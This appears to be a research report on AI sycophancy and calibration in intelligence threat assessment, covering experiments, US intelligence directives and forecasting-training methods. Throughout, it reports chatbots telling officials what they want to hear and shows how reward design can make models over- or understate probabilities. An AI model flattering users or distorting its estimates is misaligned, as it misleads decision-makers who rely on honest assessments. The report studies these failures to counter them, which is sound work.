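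Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, people stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot using GPT-5.1 gave them further sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Share of people who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from valid sequences | 29.5% |
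| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised people's confidence about as much as the one told to confirm their guesses. Random examples helped about twice as much as deliberate contradiction. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, which complicates the comparison, and a number puzzle is much simpler than a foreign crisis. Still, for an agency, the results suggest having a model select reports before giving it the official's view.

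Selective evidence may still mislead officials who have been warned about it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes an analysis by MIT researchers that compares a sycophantic chatbot to a prosecutor, who can win more convictions by choosing evidence strategically even if the judge knows the case is one-sided.

No published experiment appears to have given models the same intelligence reports and changed only the rank or preferred policy of the official asking. Bhalla and Gligorić reversed the user's opinion, and Shapira and colleagues varied the credibility of outside sources, but neither study described the user as a minister or a junior analyst. Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) addresses military use and warns that sycophantic AI would worsen existing biases and lead armed forces to trust AI too much, but its argument is theoretical.

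Senior officials in the same government often share a view, so if AI models tell them what they want to hear, the errors would probably lean the same way. If an agency served equal numbers of hawkish and complacent officials, overestimates and underestimates of threats could cancel out on average.

### Pressure on human analysts

Human analysts may also give officials the answers they want, because their careers can depend on it. Politicisation means bending intelligence judgements to suit policy preferences, whether under orders, under pressure or in anticipation of what officials want. The arguments over Iraq showed how hard the last of these is to prove, and the same difficulty affects the evidence from President Trump's second term.

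In May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy. The council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting a claim Trump had used to justify deportations. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. That August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, reportedly citing a loss of confidence. A leaked preliminary assessment from the agency had found that American strikes in June had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, and the White House had rejected it as wrong.

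The timing does not prove why either dismissal happened. But to please the administration, an analyst or model would have had to overstate the threat in the Venezuelan case and understate the remaining threat in the Iranian one.

*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that dismissals and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet. There is some evidence that CIA employees feel this pressure. *Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic about an annual survey by the agency's ombudsman for analytic integrity. The number of employees who feared that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. But the survey was voluntary, the CIA has not published the results, and it is unclear how many people answered. The survey also measures employees' fears, which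 may not reflect how often managers alter assessments.

The agencies have also been writing fewer assessments together. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring papers with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, though it has recently resumed on some. Joint papers can expose disagreements that a reader of one agency's report would not see. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending reports to Congress twice, after her team accused lawmakers of leaking.

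Analysts did not always give in to pressure to say what leaders wanted to hear. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the intelligence agencies warned of the risks before the 2026 war with Iran, but the president chose to listen to more encouraging voices, a failure the essay calls "permission capture". Making analysts or models more honest would not have fixed it, because the agencies had already given the warnings.

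### Could a model resist pressure better than an employee?

A model has no career to protect, and Shapira and colleagues found that models answered much the same whether or not the user was watching. Both facts suggest that deference in models does not work like fear of a superior. An agency can ask a model the same question many times, as if from officials with different opinions, and compare the answers. It cannot do this with an employee, who would remember the earlier questions.

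On the other hand, whoever controls a model's instructions can change its behaviour far more easily than a manager can change an analyst's. Bhalla and Gligorić nearly eliminated deference in several models by putting a set of worked examples in the prompt, and someone with the same access could presumably increase it. Training can also change how often a model defers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an automated judge to reward its answers. When the judge's instructions emphasised harmless-sounding values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the model agreed inappropriately slightly more often, by about three percentage points, than when the instructions played those values down.

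Employees can also record a dissent, complain to an ombudsman, resign or testify, and dismissing them attracts attention. A government could give a model a hidden instruction to treat an adversary's hostility as established, which would change every analyst's drafts at once without anyone having to agree. It could also replace a supplier whose model gave unwelcome answers. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, though over a dispute unrelated to intelligence estimates.

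Political pressure is likely to affect a model less than an employee only if the officials who want a particular answer cannot change the model's instructions or training, or switch to another supplier.

### Did sycophantic AI shape the decision to attack Iran?

Several commentators have argued that AI gave American leaders false confidence before they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. If they are right, AI led those leaders to underestimate a threat, since Iran retaliated more effectively and its government proved more durable than the optimists expected.

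Dawn's opinion column *Costly reliance* (2026) makes the most direct claim that AI models told decision-makers what they wanted to hear. It cites unnamed "news reports" that AI models had predicted a quick collapse of the Iranian government, popular protests, an open Strait of Hormuz and a war of a few days. Mohammed Omar's article *Was the Iran War Caused by AI Psychosis?*, on the website House of Saud, also spread the idea. It blames the false expectations on "machines optimised to tell powerful people what they wanted to hear", according to a passage quoted by Denjin, a forum commenter, who points out that this is only a hypothesis. Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a self-described "hot take", says only that it is easy to imagine that flattery from AI swayed some Pentagon leaders.

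The most detailed account of the decision suggests that most of these predictions came from people. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times reconstruction from anonymous interviews, describes a presentation that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, gave Trump on 11 February. Netanyahu and his team argued that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks, that Iran would be too weak to close the strait, and that protests would resume and might help to topple the government. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me." At a meeting the next day, the CIA's director called the scenarios for regime change "farcical". Most of Trump's sceptical advisers eventually deferred to his instincts. AI plays no part in the account of either meeting, and the White House declined to comment.

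A model could still have influenced someone beforehand, since the military reportedly used Claude for more than targeting. But the best-documented use is in targeting, as *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. One of them, Steven Feldstein, blames leaders for confusing the speed and scale of the strikes with strategic success. That confusion could have made leaders overconfident even if no model had ever agreed with them.

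To test what a model might have advised, Alex de Waal of Tufts University asked Claude for a memo to the president based only on material published by 26 February. He describes the test in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* Claude gave a rapid political collapse a probability of 10% to 15% and predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. However, de Waal ran the test after the war had begun, and checking the sources' dates cannot rule out hindsight from the model's training or searches. His prompt also asked for the risks, including how Iran would retaliate, and a general seeking support for a short war would probably have worded it differently.

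The five models that Li and colleagues tested on pre-war news were more optimistic, although nobody had told them they were advising a hawkish official. Models can therefore be too optimistic for reasons other than sycophancy, so optimism in a wartime forecast is poor evidence of it.

One AI-assisted error during the war did inflate a threat. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report prompted the US military to start planning a response. Flattery is only one possible cause of a false report, and this one circulated after the decision to go to war.

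The evidence that sycophantic AI shaped that decision is therefore weak. Such influence is plausible, but nobody has published a prompt, a model's answer or a named witness's account linking it to the president or his advisers. The records of officials' prompts before 28 February and the models' answers could settle the question.

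## What do intelligence standards require, and do they cover AI?

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the rules for writing and reviewing assessments. It requires analysts to explain their sources, assumptions and doubts. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it applies to every finished assessment, including one that a language model drafted. But neither this directive nor any published American rule on AI requires an agency to check a model's probabilities against what happens.

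### The 2004 law and Directive 203

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq. The act created the post of director of national intelligence and required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that assessments are timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and consistent with good "tradecraft" (the working methods of analysis). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned these requirements into Directive 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015.

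The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains five analytic standards. Four come almost directly from the law: objectivity, political independence, timeliness and the use of all available sources. The fifth requires analysts to follow nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate reported information from assumptions and judgements.
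4. Assess plausible alternatives.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgement has changed, and why.
8. Make accurate judgements.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

Under the eighth standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgements that the available information allows. They should also word those judgements clearly enough for someone to check them later, but the directive does not require anyone to check.

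A companion directive, number 206, governs sourcing. Analysts use its standard descriptions to tell readers how good a source's access is, how old the information is, and whether the source may be biased or part of a deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. A December 2024 supplement covers public and commercial information, and Federal News Network reports that this includes AI-powered services.

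An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can go to the ODNI ombuds, an official who advises the director on objectivity and can open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds holds no other post in ODNI and has to work independently, but reports to one of its deputy directors. In June 2026, the acting director of national intelligence removed about 50 staff in less than a week, as DiMolfetta reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). It is unclear whether the cuts affected the ombuds or the staff who evaluate assessments.

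Every agency must evaluate its own finished assessments against the standards. ODNI also reviews a selection of assessments from all the agencies and reports to Congress. Evaluators can use an ODNI scale to rate an assessment as poor, fair, good or excellent on each tradecraft standard.

ODNI has amended Directive 203 twice since 2015, once to strengthen the ombuds's position and once, in 2023, to require annual training for analysts. No amendment from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows none, but it also omits the earlier two. ODNI's archived list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203 but carries a notice that all such policies are under review.

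### Words for probability

Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms, with each term tied to a range of percentages. The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issued a similar scale, called the probability yardstick.

| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
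| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

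Adjacent ranges on the American scale share an endpoint, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, which stops analysts from arguing over a single percentage point but leaves them no term for 22%. Its least intuitive term is "realistic possibility", which a reader without the yardstick could easily take to mean 10%. Scales also differ among other allies. The Dutch armed forces use "likely" for 60% to 90%, which includes probabilities that Americans would call "very likely". A model that translates allied reports therefore needs to convert the probability terms from one scale to the other, as well as translate the language.

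Wide ranges can also hide inflation. An analyst or model that raises an estimate from 56% to 79% can still call the event "likely". The American "unlikely" is just as broad, so a minister who should act only above 30% can't tell from that word whether to act. Adding a number would solve this problem, and Directive 203 does not forbid it.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a little-known general has a 50% chance of launching a coup. One good new report might greatly change the second estimate. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have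 high confidence that an attack is likely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

### Marking an AI-drafted key judgement

In an invented case, satellite images show that Country X has tested a large rocket engine three times on the ground. Nobody has seen a flight test. A source has heard from a colleague that the country's leaders want a long-range missile soon, but the engine would also suit a satellite launcher. Last year analysts judged deployment of such a missile within two years very unlikely. They now put it at 30%. A language model receives the reports, but not the analysts' estimate, and drafts this key judgement:

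> We assess with high confidence that Country X will very likely field a missile able to strike our territory within two years. Recent tests confirm that it has solved the main technical problems. Its leaders are preparing to threaten us.

A reviewer could mark it as follows:

| Wording | Fault | Tradecraft standard |
|---|---|---|
| "high confidence … very likely" | Combines confidence and likelihood in one sentence, and the evidence supports neither | 2, 6 |
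| "field a missile" | Could mean one launcher or a whole brigade, so nobody could score it later | 8 |
| "Recent tests confirm" | Presents a judgement as a fact, and omits that the tests were on the ground | 1, 3 |
| "preparing to threaten us" | Infers intent from capability, and ignores the satellite launcher | 4, 6 |
| No mention of last year's judgement | Hides a large change from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 7 |

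A version that complies might read:

> Country X is unlikely (about 30%) to have an operational launcher for a missile that can reach our territory by the end of 2028. Our confidence is low, because we rely on one second-hand source and satellite images of three ground tests of an engine. We assume that Country X would not deploy the missile without a successful flight test, and we have seen none. The engine may instead be for a rocket that launches satellites. Last year we judged deployment very unlikely, and we have raised our estimate because of the engine tests. A flight test would raise it further. The missile would be Country X's first weapon able to reach us.

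This is more than twice as long as the draft. An analyst might keep the first two sentences as the key judgement and move the rest into the body of the assessment. That would satisfy the directive, but a hurried reader would miss most of the reasons for doubt.

### Does compliance bring accuracy?

Suppose the model had written "very likely (about 85%)" instead of "unlikely (about 30%)" in the compliant version. A good reviewer should reject it, because three ground tests do not support that figure. But the reviewer would find it much harder to object to 15% or 45%, since either number could appear with the same sources, assumption and alternative, and grading one assessment cannot show which figure is right.

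A model can learn from examples to describe sources, label assumptions and list alternatives without learning how often missile programmes succeed. If it calls a hundred developments "likely", which means a probability of at least 55%, and 40 of them happen, its probabilities are at least 15 points too high on average. Every assessment could still satisfy a reviewer. The CIA plans to use an AI tool that checks drafts against the standards, and such a tool could also approve all hundred.

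A Dutch study offers better evidence on whether rigour and accuracy go together. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) examined 105 assessments that trainee military analysts wrote from open sources during a four-week course. Two trained raters scored each assessment from 0 to 3 on seven of the nine American tradecraft standards. They did not score whether the judgements had proved correct, because that would have made the comparison circular. The researchers then searched news archives to see what had happened.

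More rigorous assessments tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.36 out of a possible 1. The link was stronger when the researchers looked only at whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. Even so, about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from assessments with poor rigour.

The results for individual standards matter more for AI. The researchers found no significant link between the Brier score and how well trainees described sources, separated facts from assumptions, analysed alternatives or addressed relevance. Those are probably among the easiest features for a language model to imitate. Trainees also made worse forecasts on difficult questions, but their rigour scores were no lower, so an agency that looked only at rigour would not have noticed the difference.

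The trainees also overestimated how likely events were, whether their estimates were above or below 50%. Events they gave an even chance happened 28% of the time. This resembles threat inflation, though the study did not separate threats from other events.

The study was not an experiment, so it can't show that rigour caused the better forecasts. More able trainees may have both written better reports and made better predictions. The raters scored old assessments and may have known how some of the events turned out. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the American scale may not suit Dutch work. They also cite earlier research in which individual raters using it often disagreed, while groups of three were much more consistent.

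Structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to counter bias, have less support. CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

The method makes analysts consider more than one explanation, but its ranking can mislead. Suppose troops near a border are there for an exercise nine times out of ten and for an attack one time in ten. The analyst then learns that the army has cancelled leave and set up field hospitals, and each fact is twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise. The odds of an attack rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. But if the analyst marks both facts as evidence against an exercise and finds nothing against an attack, the method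 ranks the attack first, even though an exercise is still more likely. If attacks were the more common explanation, the same reasoning could make an analyst underestimate the chance of an attack.

In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave a task with known correct probabilities to analysts who had just learned the technique and to colleagues who used no particular method. The trained group judged the usefulness of information better, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. A statistical correction worked far better than the technique. Adjusting each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. However, the task was artificial, and the technique might help more when an analyst has overlooked an explanation.

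Some scholars doubt that numerical accuracy is always the right test. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, objects to attaching probabilities to judgements based on little data and few historical precedents, and proposes mapping the arguments behind a judgement to decide how certain it is. Such a map would help a reader see why analysts suspect Country X. But it would not show ministers, who must decide whether to pay for precautions, how often judgements of that kind turn out to be right.

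### American rules on AI

The AI-specific rules for American intelligence have changed several times since 2024. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for managing AI risks. ODNI issued its own AI directive, number 505, based on both documents, in January 2025. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026.

Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is still on the archived official list. A later amendment dealt with Trump's repeal of a diversity order, but ODNI does not appear to have published a version without the references to Biden's memorandum. The directive is probably still in effect because the laws it is based on remain in force, but it calls for agencies to follow risk practices from a framework that Trump seems to have rescinded.

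Under Directive 505, intelligence staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject a model's output. Agencies must audit their AI periodically and tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced intelligence data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Most of these rules do not apply to a free public chatbot that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

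Directive 505 leaves a gap in calibration testing. It refers questions of analytic bias to Directive 203, which contains no test of a model's probabilities. Directive 505 also requires tests for "unexpected performance shifts", but a model that has always overestimated the probability of threats by 20 percentage points will not show a shift. An agency could notice the problem during a general performance audit, but only if it chose to compare forecasts with outcomes.

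Congress strengthened the testing rules in December 2025. The amended law, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires agencies to track their AI's performance, including its efficacy, fairness and trustworthiness. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must also set testing standards in proportion to risk. The law's examples of common uses are translation and object recognition, not forecasting, and it does not mention calibration.

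Congress added that these testing provisions do not authorise officials to make a supplier alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". This limit could usefully protect against politicisation by discouraging agencies from asking for a model whose assessments of China are milder or harsher. Asking that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time should not violate the limit, because the aim is to match forecasts to outcomes. Officials may still find it hard to tell the two requests apart if the correction lowers every estimate about one country.

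The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum, orders the agencies to adopt AI faster and bans using it to "embed ideological bias". A new governance policy and a classified annex were due by early September, and agencies had to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October. No public version of the policy or the testing methods appears to exist, and some of this material may be classified.

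The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition covers calibration only if an agency's requirements do. If an agency requires only fluent drafts that follow Directive 203, a model could meet the definition and still overstate every threat. The unpublished testing methods might include calibration, but the memorandum does not require agencies to test for it.

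### Is a responsible analyst enough?

Pfaff argued in June 2026 that current tradecraft policy cannot answer how to validate judgements that come from a machine, or how to keep analysts from losing their skills and relying on AI too much. She made five proposals:

- show which parts of an assessment came from AI, and describe the prompts;
- reinforce dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques;
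- use several models together with human judgement;
- train analysts to recognise AI's errors, biases and overconfidence;
- keep audit logs, add validation steps and review cases in which AI contributed to mistakes.

Publishing the prompts would disclose more than the notice that Directive 505 requires. A reader who learns that the analyst asked "when will the attack come?" can suspect that the question shaped the answer. The proposal for structured techniques has weaker support, because the best-known one did little to improve accuracy.

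The proposed reviews of mistakes would be valuable but could miss much of the inflation, because a hundred estimates that are each ten points too high may never prompt a review. Reviews could also lead to the kind of overcorrection that followed earlier intelligence failures. Pfaff's validation steps could help with both problems if they included scoring ordinary forecasts, but she does not say what the steps would involve.

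The directives imply a case that current standards are enough, though nobody seems to have argued it at length. Directive 203 applies to the finished assessment, however an analyst produced it. If a model overstates a missile programme, a named analyst is still responsible for the text and has to defend it to managers. A duty to explain sources and uncertainty would also outlast a rule written for today's models, which might be out of date within a year. The Cipher Brief's essay on AI-native analysis supports part of this case. Its contributors, who build such systems, want accountable people to make the judgements because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

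This is a good argument against letting a model publish alone, and a responsible analyst would probably catch errors as obvious as those in the first draft about Country X. But the analyst doesn't see enough cases to notice small, steady errors. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to threats whose true probability is 30%. An analyst who signs 20 such estimates should see about six of the threats occur instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 1,000 independent estimates, an agency should see about 300 instead of 400, a difference that would almost never be due to chance. The agency can therefore detect a bias that none of its analysts could reasonably have noticed, but no published rule requires it to check for one.

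The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues for a different change, giving more weight to relevance to decision-makers. It objects that Directive 203 lists relevance only fifth among its nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth of eight pages. More relevant assessments would be useful, but if agencies gave relevance more weight without also scoring accuracy, analysts and models might become more likely to write what officials want to read.

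## How could a model be trained to give calibrated threat assessments?

Developers can train a language model to be calibrated by having it forecast thousands of events whose outcomes it cannot know, and rewarding it according to what happened. This works fairly well for public questions that are settled within weeks or months. Nobody has shown that it works for assessments of hidden weapons. A badly designed reward can also make a model overstate or understate threats.

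### Why a missed attack should not count extra

Suppose the evidence leads a model to a probability *q* that an attack will come, and it reports *r*. Under the Brier score, its penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the attack comes and *r*² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is therefore:

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

The slope of this expression, −2*q*(1 − *r*) + 2(1 − *q*)*r*, is zero only when *r* = *q*, where the penalty is lowest, so the model does best by reporting its true estimate.

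A developer might object that missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm, and multiply the penalty for misses by *c*. The expected penalty becomes:

*cq*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

The slope is now zero when *cq*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *q*)*r*, which gives:

*r* = *cq*/(*cq* + 1 − *q*)

If *q* is 10% and *c* is 9, the best report is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 50%, so training with this reward teaches the model to report a 10% chance of attack as 50%. Punishing false alarms nine times as heavily instead would teach it to report a 50% chance as 10%. Agencies that punish analysts more for missed threats than for false alarms give them the same incentive to exaggerate as the first reward gives the model.

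The formula multiplies the odds of attack by *c*, so a reader who knew *c* could divide by it to recover the calibrated estimate. A minister reading a key judgement won't know *c*. The greater harm from a missed attack should therefore lower the decision-maker's threshold for acting rather than change the training reward.

Developers can also introduce unequal penalties by accident. In a common training algorithm called GRPO, a model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose a model's forecasts for an attack range from 5% to 15%. Their squared errors differ by at most 0.02 if no attack happens and by up to 0.18 if one does. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the attack count about a ninth as much as it should, so *c* is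 roughly 1/9. The model then learns to report about 1% when the true probability is 10%, and the distortion grows as the forecasts fall.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this drift in an artificial task with known probabilities. Standard GRPO pushed the model to forecast 1% for everything less likely than not and 99% for everything more likely. Without the division, the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies fell from 24 percentage points to 0.2. Both versions were on the right side of 50% equally often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the fault. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distorted target has the same form as the formula above, extended to questions with several answers. In threat assessment, the main danger is underestimation, because most attacks are unlikely in any given month.

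### Questions whose answers the model cannot know

A model's knowledge ends at about the date of its latest training text, so it has to forecast anything later. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used this to turn news into training questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. One model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly settle, chose the best of the rest, and rewrote any that gave away the answer. More than 40% of the chosen questions had contained the answer outright, despite instructions to avoid this. Filtering left about 52,000 of the 745,000 questions. When the researchers trained a model on unfiltered questions instead, its forecasts got worse.

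The model also needs background articles from before the forecast date. Date filters in web search are unreliable because publishers update old pages, so Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and no articles from the month before each answer. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, that about 1.65% of the system's search results revealed information from after the forecast date. The effect on the system's scores was tiny, even under pessimistic assumptions.

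The choice of questions can leak information too. A question such as "will they attack before the end of the year?" can be settled in June only if they attack. A collection of questions settled by June will contain too many attacks, and a model trained on it would learn to overestimate how likely attacks are. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided this in their test by including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repetition would have let the model memorise outcomes.

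*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a stricter approach of training a model on questions that nobody can yet answer. This prevents the answers from leaking to the model, but the developer has to wait for every result.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and about 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Market prices did better than all three, at 0.151. Training also reduced the model's average calibration error from 8.9 points to 6.2.

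A larger model gained more from training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put it slightly ahead of leading general models of the time, such as Gemini 3 Pro. However, the training questions ran to December 2025 and the test questions came from spring 2025, so the model may have learned something about the test period from later events. The test by Turtel and colleagues did not have this weakness.

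Ye and colleagues had a model forecast the same event on several dates, searching for news each time. To separate better searching from better judgement, they then gave different models the same articles. They scored forecasts with a version of the Brier score for questions with several answers, which runs from 0 to 2. The trained model's judgement improved its score by about 0.06, while the articles it found improved it by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training had mostly taught the model to turn evidence into probabilities. An agency could benefit from this skill, but it would not reveal a missile that no source has reported.

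Outcomes are a noisy training signal, since an attack with a 10% chance sometimes happens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reduces the noise by using market prices in place of outcomes. An intelligence agency could similarly train a model on its analysts' probabilities, which would be easy, but the model would learn any threat inflation already in them.

### Rewarding correct answers as well as calibration

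Some threat questions need an answer as well as a probability, such as what a shipment of aluminium tubes is for. If developers reward only calibration, a model can score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a point for being correct:

Reward = *k* − (*r* − *k*)²

Here *k* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *r* is the model's confidence. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model reports *r* = *p*, its expected reward is *p* minus the expected Brier penalty, *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true confidence.

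The proof does not work for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, a model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0, than by giving an answer with an even chance of being right, which earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a model to answer questions from ten or fewer paragraphs. In many examples, they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. Training on correctness alone left an average calibration error of 37 points, because the model was confident even when the evidence was missing. A reward that combined correctness with calibration cut the error to 3 points and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Training with missing evidence is a useful precedent for intelligence work, where the most important report may not exist.

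On harder questions, this reward made a model too reluctant to guess. Chandak and colleagues found that it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Under the reward formula, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.05², or 0.0025, more than no guess. When they added a second point for correctness, such answers fell to about 4%, with no loss in the calibration reward. A model that never guesses would avoid inflating threats but would miss unlikely explanations that turn out to be true.

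### Correcting and averaging forecasts

An agency that cannot retrain its supplier's model can still correct the numbers it produces. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log odds = *a* × old log odds + *b*

If *a* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. The term *b* moves all of them towards yes or all of them towards no, so it is the term that can remove threat inflation. It could also undo the effect of the unequal penalty described above, since setting *b* to −ln 9 turns a reported 50% back into 10%.

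Alur and colleagues thought that preference training had made models too cautious, so they set *a* to about 1.73 and left *b* at zero. This turns 80% into 92% and 10% into 2%. They also averaged ten forecasts for each question, which helps because some of the errors in separate runs cancel out:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, with *a* fixed at 1.73 | 0.1076 |
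| Average, with a correction fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Average, with a correction fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

The correction fitted to a different set of questions gave only about half as much improvement as the one fitted to the same set. An agency that plans to correct secret estimates with public data may therefore get less improvement than it would by fitting the correction to secret data.

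The fixed correction may also be out of date. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), it made a newer set of forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that Cassi skips this step because it finds current models already broadly calibrated. Cassi's system was then tied with xAI's for the lead among AI entries on ForecastBench.

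Pushing forecasts away from 50% also magnifies contradictions. If a model puts the chance of an attack at 60% and the chance of no attack at 60% too, the correction raises each to 67%, and the total rises from 120% to 134%. In the 2026 study, this type of inconsistency grew by 61%. Training on outcomes may not fix this problem. *OpenForecaster*, a post about Chandak and colleagues' model, reports that training made its long-term forecasts more consistent overall but worsened contradictions between a question and its opposite by 46% on one measure. During training, a developer could ask each question both ways, subtract the second answer from 100%, and average the result with the first answer.

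Each model needs its own correction. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-4o leaned strongly towards "no" in tests, while GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes". A correction fitted to GPT-4o would therefore make GPT-5.4's forecasts worse. Different subjects may also need different corrections. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a shared correction plus a small adjustment for each source of questions, and keeps each adjustment close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger one. An agency could make similar adjustments for each country or type of weapon.

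Platt scaling matters most when nearly all outcomes are the same, as they are with most warnings of war. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether cancer trials would finish. By one definition, 94% did. No model's original forecasts beat giving every trial the same probability, but all four models' forecasts did after recalibration. The models could tell the trials apart to some extent, but poor calibration had hidden this.

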